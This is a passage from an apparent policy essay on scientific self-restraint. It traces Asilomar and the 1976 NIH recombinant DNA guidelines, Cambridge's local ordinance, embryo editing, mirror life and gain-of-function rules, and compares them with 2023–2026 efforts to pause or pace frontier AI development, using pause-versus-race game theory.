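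Berg's committee published its letter in July 1974, asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee advised caution about splicing in other animal DNA but asked for no limits on the rest of molecular biology. The Center for Genetics and Society calls this self-imposed moratorium on basic research unprecedented and says it worked.

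The evidence that everyone complied with the pause comes largely from participants such as Berg. Nobody inspected laboratories, and the committee could not punish anyone. But a biologist who broke the pause would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have exposed the breach to the people who reviewed her papers and grant applications. A company that trains an AI model in secret, however, can profit from it without revealing how or when it trained the model.

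In February 1975 about 140 researchers from around the world met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California. In *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, Rogers, who covered the meeting as a journalist, remembers a gathering of the field's leading figures. Apart from reporters, only four participants were non-scientists, according to one of them, writing in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* reports that Berg later put the media's share of attendees at about 15 per cent.

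The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, which left the question of how to do the experiments safely. The scientists disagreed even on that. Some thought the dangers exaggerated, and others resented any interference. Containment, which uses laboratory barriers and weakened organisms to prevent escapes, helped them reach agreement. Participants could rank experiments by risk and match each rank to a level of containment, so they no longer had to choose between a ban and complete freedom. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, pressed for bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory.

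The second was a warning from the lawyers about how severely society would punish the scientists if a modified microbe escaped and hurt someone. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and a large majority voted for it on the last morning. It allowed most work to resume under restrictions but kept the most dangerous experiments on hold. The 1976 NIH Guidelines followed this outline.

### The critics of Asilomar

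According to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, many of the scientists feared that Congress would pass heavy legislation if they could not agree, and saw their own guidelines as the quickest way to resume their research. On this view, the conference was partly an attempt to keep government out. The people who would benefit from the research decided what counted as a risk, with almost no input from those an accident might have harmed.

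The meeting's defenders concede part of the criticism. At a reunion 25 years later, many of the original leaders joined historians, ethicists and officials to ask whether anyone could repeat Asilomar. They agreed that it had succeeded only because the organisers had limited the discussion to safety. This gave the scientists something precise to vote on, and they reached a result in four days that a debate about the proper limits of genetic engineering would not have produced. But because the discussion was so narrow, the public never accepted the settlement. Rogers recalls that the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard, afterwards warned of bioengineered monsters. The scientists also reached no agreement about human heredity, which technology would sooner or later allow them to alter.

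### Embryo editing and mirror life

The postponed question came up again with CRISPR, a method that made it much easier to edit DNA at a chosen place. In 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser, joined Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, and others in discouraging any attempt to create babies with edited genes. That December, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to make such attempts until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society had reached broad agreement.

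He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, secretly edited human embryos and announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from them. He said he wanted to protect the girls from HIV. In the Berggruen Institute's *The Humility of Bioscientists*, Doudna recalls that the Chinese government quickly shut his laboratory, cancelled his funding and jailed him. The scientists' norm had not stopped him, and the state punished him only after the children were born. Doudna believes that most researchers still share the sense of common responsibility behind the restraint. Even if she is right, it took only one researcher to do what the others had agreed not to do. Patent holders can do more than appeal for restraint, because they can refuse permission to use their methods. Public Health Post's *Science, Fast and Slow* reports that some CRISPR patent holders have barred certain lines of research.

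The most recent halt concerns mirror life. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known organisms use the same form of each type of molecule. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune defences, antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria mostly work by recognising shape, so they might fail to stop it. In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning in *Science* and urged their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a large American grant to build mirror cells. The lawyer Rahul Matthan reports in a column for the Indian newspaper Mint that follow-up meetings were held in Manchester and at the Pasteur Institute, and that the moratorium has held.

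Matthan gives five reasons why scientists halted work toward mirror bacteria. The researchers agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no companies had invested in the work, the community was small, no state was trying to get there first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own research. He argues that the halt needed all five together, but his one case can't show that each was necessary. He also omits that nobody could yet build a mirror bacterium, which made restraint easier. The scientists gave up a distant prospect, whereas Berg's colleagues had stopped experiments they could have done that week.

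### Do small fields and low stakes explain the results?

People who compare these episodes with AI often shorten the list to a small field, little money and no race between states.

| Episode | Field | Money at stake | Race between states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | A few laboratories | Little, though Paris hoped to fund nuclear power | War approaching | Failed |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | American laboratories and journals | Little | War in Europe | Held |
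| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Small | Little | None that the scientists knew of | Held until rules replaced it |
| Embryo editing, 2015 | Large and worldwide | Growing | None | Broken in 2018 |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Small | Almost none | None | Has held so far |
| AI pause letter, 2023 | Few leading companies, many researchers | Tens of billions of dollars | US and China | No pause |

Restraint held in both cases that meet all three conditions, which supports the claim, though two cases are limited evidence. But Szilard's plan failed in 1939 even though the field was small and little money was involved. Rivalry between states both helped and hindered restraint. It made Szilard's plan urgent and an agreement with German physicists unthinkable, and a year later it helped unite the Americans behind Breit's committee. The embryo editors faced no race between states, and one of them still went against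 the others.

The table does not show what each laboratory expected the others to do. Joliot-Curie had just read a letter from Fermi that mentioned competing experiments but did not mention secrecy, and he had good reason to think someone else would publish if he did not.

### A game of pausing and racing

A simple game shows how such expectations can decide the outcome. Two laboratories each choose to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 4 points if both pause and 2 if both race. A laboratory that pauses alone gets 0 because its rival takes the lead. In the first version of the game, a laboratory that races alone gets 3.

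| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other laboratory pauses. Pausing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pausing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. Both laboratories prefer a joint pause to every other outcome, yet each will race if it thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to pause.

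If racing alone is instead worth 5, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market, the expected value of racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. This exceeds 4*p* for every value of *p*, so a laboratory does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will pause. This second game is a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call the first a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but each is tempted to chase a hare alone.

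The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, trust is enough, and anything that lets each side see what the other is doing will help. So will reducing the loss to a laboratory that pauses alone. If that outcome were worth 1 point instead of 0, a 50 per cent chance that the other laboratory would pause would be enough to justify pausing. Szilard's plan to record the date of each discovery and Breit's promise of later publication both served to reduce this loss. Szilard also suggested extra pay for young physicists who had to give up publications before they had made their names. None of this would be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where someone has to make racing less attractive. A penalty of more than 2 points for racing would make pausing the better choice whatever the other side did.

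The game also shows why a pause is easier in a small field. If a laboratory's rivals decide independently, and one racer is enough to spoil the pause, a two-thirds chance that all the rivals stop requires each to be about 87 per cent likely to stop when there are three of them, and 96 per cent likely when there are ten.

Commentators on AI often do not say which game they have in mind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company that slows alone risks defeat. That is true of both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Fountain's NPR report, *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (2026), describes a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Read literally, that is the stag hunt. Which game applies depends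 on what a company expects to gain by racing while the others stop. An executive who believes the next model could escape human control should expect less from winning than one who sees a huge market and little danger. Agreement about the danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

### The AI pause letters

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The *Harvard International Review* reports that more than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Development continued. Matthan judges that AI met none of his five conditions. Most companies thought they could control their models and were already worth tens of billions of dollars, and the US and China had built national strategies around AI. Some famous researchers urged caution,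 but the companies' founders made the decisions. In 2025 the same institute gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks that a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection would hold even if every company had paused. But it overlooks work that did not depend on better models, such as drafting laws and finding ways to check whether a company has stopped training.

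Three years later, in July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies complained that the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research did not exist. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei and several co-founders and chief scientists, and the total later passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

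Unlike Berg's committee, which named the experiments that scientists should put off, the July signatories named none and asked someone else to build the means of stopping. Their statement could still make each company think it more likely that the others would cooperate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. By then, the US government had shown that it could hold back a model. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of another. These restrictions applied to the use of finished models, so the companies could keep training new ones.

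The Hugging Face breach moved the executives further. Vermeer had suggested in 2024 that a serious incident might produce the consensus that AI lacked, and something close to that consensus followed. In early September, the legislators behind three state AI laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). In his essay of 12 September, Amodei said he had changed his mind because of the breach and the growing role of AI in building its successors. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

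He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. In game-theoretic terms, the evaluators are the most useful part, because they would let each company know whether its rivals were keeping their commitments.

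*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They did not all endorse the same thing. Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Musk expected research to continue much as before and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies would then keep building more powerful models in private, much as the physicists continued their research in private in 1940.

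Governments were less receptive. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance. Alberto quotes both in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and concludes that the slowdown will not happen. Commercial pressure had not eased either. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any leading company could in theory slow down at any time, but competition had driven much of the progress and Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing.

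### The companies' own pauses

Some companies have nevertheless paused or delayed work on their own initiative. Axios reported in July that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage in building a model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

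This is more than any company did in response to the 2023 letter, and it shows that a leading company can pause briefly on its own without being ruined. The sacrifice is still modest, because smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time, and Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier. Anthropic can also resume without any outsider's agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the wider strategy of setting a good example while staying at the front, because a company that does so also encourages its rivals to race.

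The old criticism of Asilomar has returned in a harsher form. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei's own company is winning the race. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect established companies from new ones. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* contrasts the scientists who led in 1975 with the very rich businessmen raising the alarm today. The contrast is fair, but the biologists also had interests to protect, since they stood to lose research time and reputations. AI executives have shareholders as well, and an agreement to slow down could preserve the lead of whoever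 is ahead when it starts, though a company that wants this can still be right about the danger.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei now wants Congress to consider making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and giving the government power to block training. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. On the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with proof of safeguards before each new step. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that large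 companies can afford and start-ups cannot.

Amodei's demand for a law makes sense if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because promises and evaluators would not be enough to stop them from racing without a penalty. An American law could penalize Anthropic, OpenAI and their domestic rivals for racing, but it would not apply to developers in China, whose freely downloadable models are catching up, according to Axios.

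## Safety rules attached to research funding: recombinant DNA after 1975

The AI executives who now ask for a law want safety rules backed by a penalty, which their own promises lack. American biologists came under such rules in 1976 without a new law. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded much of the country's biomedical research, so it could make safety rules a condition of its grants. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the recombinant DNA guidelines on 23 June 1976, and laboratories that ignored them risked losing their NIH funding.

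An NIH committee had started work on the rules right after the Asilomar conference. Its July 1975 draft drew many critical letters, mostly for being too lax, and a new subcommittee rewrote it. In December the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the resulting rules were considerably stricter and more detailed than the ones the scientists had agreed on at Asilomar.

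### Two scales of containment

The committee could not measure the danger, because there was no known case of spliced DNA producing a hazardous organism. Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that the committee would begin with strict containment, relax it only on substantial new evidence, and review the rules at least once a year.

Physical containment had four levels. A P1 laboratory was an ordinary one, where researchers handled microbes on an open bench by standard methods and the public could walk in. At P2, staff limited access during experiments and used a safety cabinet for work that produced a lot of airborne droplets. A P3 laboratory lay behind airlocks or double doors, and its ventilation drew air in from the corridor. All work in open vessels took place inside cabinets. A P4 laboratory was a separate building or a sealed zone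 of the kind used to contain the most lethal germs. People entered and left through changing rooms and showers, and a treatment system decontaminated the exhaust air.

Biological containment depended on the organism, which in most experiments was K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that does not usually settle in the human bowel. The EK1 level used ordinary K-12 with a carrier for the foreign DNA that was unlikely to spread to other bacteria. For EK2, geneticists had to weaken the bacterium or the carrier, for instance by making the bacterium sensitive to bile, and then show in laboratory tests that the spliced DNA almost never survived outside special conditions. EK3 required further tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977, NIH had certified three combinations of bacterium and carrier for EK2, and nobody had submitted one for EK3.

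For the time being, NIH barred its grantees from splicing DNA from dangerous pathogens, copying the genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, or releasing modified organisms into the environment. They also could not make a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors or farmers relied on if the microbe did not acquire that resistance naturally.

### One experiment, from application to approval

Suppose a biologist in 1976 wanted to copy a chicken gene in bacteria. The rules did not forbid her experiment, so she next checked what they required for DNA from chickens. She might well begin with a "shotgun" experiment, in which enzymes cut up all of the animal's DNA and bacteria take in a mixture of the fragments. The rules required tighter containment for these mixtures than for a single purified gene, because some fragments might contain unknown harmful genes.

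| Source of the mixed DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals, birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Fish, frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

The chicken experiment therefore needed P3 and EK2. The biologist could go down one step on either scale if she first purified the gene to 99 per cent and showed that no harmful genes were present. Once she had isolated bacteria with only the fragment she wanted and studied it rigorously, she could continue at P2 with ordinary K-12. With human DNA she would have started at P4, because no EK3 bacteria existed. Few P4 laboratories were available. The committee ranked primate DNA highest because its genes might work in the human body and the tissue might contain viruses that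 infect people.

A researcher proposed the classification of her experiment herself in her grant application. A biohazard committee at her university certified that the laboratory met the required containment level. The scientists reviewing the application for NIH then checked her assessment, and any disagreements they could not settle went to the national advisory committee or an NIH office.

Oversight of recombinant DNA research was closer to peer review than to policing. Thirteen of the national committee's 14 members were scientists or doctors. One of them, Roy Curtiss, had built a weakened bacterium that NIH certified as EK2, and David Hogness, who led the first drafting group, had signed Berg's 1974 letter. The arrangement was therefore weak on independence, although few outsiders could have judged whether such a bacterium was safe. It was stronger on punishment, because academic biologists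 could do little without grants.

The rules initially bound only scientists with NIH funding. Other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, soon applied them to their own grantees. Singer expected private laboratories to comply voluntarily.

### Cambridge holds its own inquiry

On the day Fredrickson issued the Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing, called by Mayor Alfred Vellucci, on Harvard's plan for a special containment laboratory. Earlier that month, a local weekly, the *Boston Phoenix*, had put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Harvard and MIT professors testified at the hearing, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

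The scientists were divided. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, opposed the research, while his colleague Walter Gilbert helped set up counters in the street to explain it. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the halt by three months.

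The council also set up a review board of eight residents. According to an opinion article in Observer (2026), they included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and spent 25 hours deliberating. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, describes Vellucci as peevish at the meeting, where he asked for 90 more days of prohibition and got 30. On 7 February he too voted for the ordinance, which passed 9–0.

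The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned the NIH rules into law for every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever funded it. It required EK2 bacteria for all P3 experiments and banned any experiment that NIH ranked as more hazardous. Laboratories had to check whether the organisms they made resisted common antibiotics, and try to monitor whether any survived in their workers' intestines. Each institution's committee had to include a community representative with no ties to the institution. A new city committee would visit laboratories, review every proposal and create a way for staff to report violations. The ordinance also required premises free of rodents and insects, a problem for Harvard because its biology building was infested.

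Cambridge's arrangement was more mature than NIH's on several of the five markers. It covered privately funded research, gave officials outside the universities a right to inspect, and let the city penalize violators whether or not they had a grant. The fine of $200 a day was trivial compared with the $600,000 that Harvard spent on its laboratory, but the health commissioner could also close a facility. Cambridge could use NIH's technical scale for classifying experiments, so eight residents did not have to invent one and the city could concentrate on enforcement.

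A drawback of local control was that if NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, researchers in Cambridge still needed the city committee's approval to use the lower level. By October 1978, the federal government had loosened its rules but the city had not, so The Harvard Crimson's *Send in the Clones* (1978) suggested that Harvard's new laboratory might open with more precautions than the federal rules required.

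### Did clear rules build an industry?

Cambridge is now one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. An Observer article credits the rules, arguing that regulation built the city's future rather than killing it, and urges citizens' assemblies on AI in the same spirit. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) supports a version of this claim with archival research, and MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) describes the mechanism Scheffler found.

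Investors would fund exciting research, but a company also needed factories, and a bank lending money for a building wanted assurance that the owner could still get permits ten years later. The local rules gave lenders some of that assurance because they covered products as well as research. Neighbouring towns copied them, and requests for such rules increasingly came from property developers and the state's biotechnology council. When Cambridge accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws in the late 1970s, officials at the biotechnology company Biogen reminded the city to restore them.

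In 1981 the council extended its rules to recombinant DNA manufacturing and made the companies share the cost of enforcement. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported an 8–1 vote, with only Vellucci opposed. Biogen, which had announced plans to move to the city, said it would happily follow the NIH rules, and it opened its Cambridge laboratory in 1982. By then the mayor had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes", as *From Controversy to Cure* quotes him.

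Other evidence weakens the claim. Harvard and MIT supplied the scientists, and local professors helped found the companies, including Biogen. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that the Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis left to work in a more secure laboratory in New York, and that others went abroad. Some early companies sought lighter rules elsewhere, especially in California. A large biotechnology industry developed there too, so growth did not require Cambridge-style regulation.

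The departures do not entirely contradict Scheffler's argument, since uncertainty about future rules may have driven people away until the city settled the matter. But the rules also imposed little burden. They mostly followed a federal standard that grew weaker, and public fear faded quickly. The Cambridge record shows that an industry can flourish under clear local rules, and it offers good evidence that those rules made buildings easier to finance. It offers little evidence of what would happen to an industry under rules that stopped its most profitable work.

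### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH made its first major revision to the Guidelines in December 1978 and then amended them about every three months for several years. Researchers had doubted from the start that modified bacteria would thrive outside the laboratory, because an unneeded foreign gene usually slows growth. In its 1976 impact statement, NIH calculated that a modified strain would fall from 90 per cent of a population to one bacterium in a million after 207 generations if it grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural competitor. At one generation an hour, that would take a little over eight days. NIH noted in the same document that a gene for antibiotic resistance could be an exception, because it could help its host survive.

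In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that inserting foreign DNA would not turn the K-12 strain into an epidemic germ, because the strain lacked too many of the necessary traits. Wallace Rowe, a member of the national committee, and Malcolm Martin then led a test designed to reveal any danger. Their team put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 and fed the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The results appeared in 1979 and supported further relaxation of the rules.

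Biologists also discovered in 1977 that animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium with a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to make a working animal protein.

These findings were good evidence about K-12 but weaker evidence about other organisms. A microbe that cannot start an epidemic might still harm the person who handles it. But NIH had promised to start with strict rules and adjust them, and it did so as the findings came in. In the history of recombinant DNA, the Guidelines are the strongest example of the fifth marker, rules that change with evidence.

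Politics also favoured relaxing the rules. Senator Edward Kennedy had sponsored a bill to create a national commission for biology like the one for atomic energy. Xconomy attributes the bill's failure partly to hostility between two committee chairmen in the House of Representatives. Kennedy postponed action on the bill in September 1977, shortly before the NIH committee began to loosen the rules. Reassuring findings made a law look unnecessary, so scientists who disliked the bill had a motive to emphasise them, though this does not make the mouse experiment less informative.

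### Companies and the Coordinated Framework

Without the Kennedy bill, companies that took no federal money remained outside the national rules. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that an agency could enforce the Guidelines only against researchers it funded. Many companies still sent their plans to NIH for approval. They had reason to do so while NIH's approval reassured a nervous public, but NIH could not have compelled them.

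In June 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws and agencies. The Food and Drug Administration would handle engineered medicines and foods, the Department of Agriculture would handle plants and animals that might spread pests or disease, and the Environmental Protection Agency would handle pesticides and certain microbes. Officials were to judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, not by whether its genes had been spliced.

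The framework covered companies because these laws applied to anyone who wanted to sell or release a product. It did less to control private laboratories that kept dangerous organisms indoors and sold nothing. It also left gaps where new products did not fit old laws. In 2016, for example, the Department of Agriculture decided it had no grounds to regulate a gene-edited mushroom because the mushroom contained no DNA from a plant pest.

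The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) provides that if NIH ever abolishes its guidelines, the last version stays in force in the city.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but in 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to influenza much as humans do. Supporters hoped such work would help predict pandemics, but opponents feared it might cause one.

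In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House again used its control of research money, suspending new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more deadly in mammals. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. Few projects reached that review, because funding officials first had to decide that a proposal met the definition.

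A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and research institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. The replacement arrived fourteen months later.

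The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding any experiment that meets two conditions. The experiment must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it evade a vaccine or reviving an extinct pathogen, and it must be capable of causing serious harm to society. The first outcome on the list, making an agent more harmful, expressly includes creating mirror organisms, which scientists had so far avoided by agreement.

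A scientist who applies for funding must state in writing whether the work meets the definition. If it might, the institution's review committee prepares a risk assessment and a plan to change the experiment so that it falls outside the ban. A single national body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the funding agency. That body may audit up to a quarter of the statements from scientists who said their work was not dangerous. Anyone whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

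The audits correct a weakness of the 1976 rules, which relied heavily on a researcher's first assessment. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who welcomes the policy, thinks peer review cannot provide this check because scientists avoid criticising colleagues who may later judge their grant applications. He also dismisses the claim that researchers cannot tell dangerous experiments from ordinary ones. However, Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concern that limits on carefully regulated work will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

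The text partly supports those who find the boundary unclear. It states that dangerous research should not go ahead in any circumstance, but a footnote tells officials to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so both a strict review body and a lenient one could claim to follow it. The "independent third-party review body" is also less independent than its title suggests, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it, although members must not have conflicts of interest.

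The policy still covers privately funded research only in part. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must report dangerous work even when someone else pays for it. Those that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though they risk losing future grants and contracts if they don't. The government acknowledges in the policy that banning the work for everyone would require a new statute. The policy also exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. With that exception, a scientist may design a dangerous virus on a computer, with or without AI, as long as the proposal doesn't include making it.

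### Graded safety levels at AI companies

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic modelled the levels loosely on biosafety levels, the modern counterparts of P1 to P4. A model at the second level showed early signs of dangerous abilities, and one at the third substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Higher levels required stronger protection against theft of the weights and misuse by customers. Anthropic promised to pause if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted graded thresholds of their own.

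The two NIH scales have rough equivalents in AI. Locked-down servers resemble physical containment, since they keep a model's weights from getting out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests resembles crippling a bacterium, since it is meant to limit the harm if someone gains access. But NIH accepted a crippled strain only after its committee examined detailed test data, and K-12 stayed much the same from one experiment to the next. AI companies replace their models every few months, so test results for one model may be a poor guide to its successor.

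The bigger difference lies in who has authority over the rules.

| | NIH Guidelines, 1976 | US pathogen policy, 2026 | AI company framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The funder | The White House | The company |
| Who sets the level first | The researcher | The researcher | The company |
| Who checks | University committee and NIH | Institution's committee and a national body | The company and evaluators it admits |
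| Main penalty | Loss of grants | Loss of grants for up to five years | Fines in some states |

California law now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer still decides what its framework contains and may revise it if it publishes the change and a justification. The maximum fine is tiny beside what Anthropic raised on the stock market in November, much as Cambridge's $200 fine was beside Harvard's laboratory. Cambridge could also close the laboratory, and California's officials have no comparable power.

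Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, as it was free to do. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The rewritten policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

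Anthropic's pledge mattered most when the company would have to stop alone, though it could cite the disadvantage of doing so, as in the pause game, to defend removing the pledge. NIH relaxed its rules after experiments suggested the hazard was smaller than people had feared, whereas Anthropic removed its commitment because of what rivals might do. A biologist who worried about a faster competitor could ask NIH for an exception but could not rewrite the Guidelines herself.

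A company that does not need public money also avoids having its plans reviewed before work begins. A government could try to recover some of that influence by attaching conditions to its AI contracts, but a developer with enough private customers could turn the contracts down. Product law like that used in the Coordinated Framework would apply to every company that sells a model in the United States, but it would come too late for hazards that arise before a sale, as in the Hugging Face breach.

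## Technical standards bodies and light regulation: the internet

The US government funded the early internet, as it had funded gene-splicing research, but its funding agencies attached no comparable safety rules. They wanted a working network that private companies would eventually run. Engineers wrote the network's technical rules, a non-profit organisation came to manage its names and addresses, and in 1997 the White House decided that industry should lead on most of the rest.

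### How the government handed over the backbone

The Defense Department paid for the first research on the internet. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) took over with NSFNET, which at first linked six supercomputer centres. It became the country's internet backbone, the long-distance network that connected regional networks. NSF counts about 2,000 connected computers in 1986 and more than 2 million by 1993.

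NSF did impose one important condition, a policy that limited commercial traffic on its backbone. According to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, the few commercial networks of the time set up an exchange in 1991 to pass traffic directly to each other. Vermeer writes that NSF deliberately encouraged private companies to build their own long-distance networks.

NSF then planned to close its backbone. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) describes the work from inside Merit, the Michigan organisation that ran the backbone. NSF chose companies to build exchange points where commercial backbones could meet, and it helped regional networks pay for their new connections. The regional networks all missed the 31 October 1994 deadline for moving, one by a day and others by three or four months. A Merit engineer compared huge routing files line by line until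 the old and new versions matched. Nine days before the final shutdown, Merit planned to cut the remaining links to expose any hidden dependence on the old network, but several operators protested that they would lose internet access altogether. Merit made separate arrangements for them, and the backbone closed smoothly on 30 April 1995.

The privatisation took years of public planning and money, so "hands-off" describes it poorly. The government was hands-off afterwards, setting no rules for how private backbones should connect or what they could charge each other. The Internet Society article traces that choice to NSF and then to the federal communications regulator.

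### Rough consensus and running code

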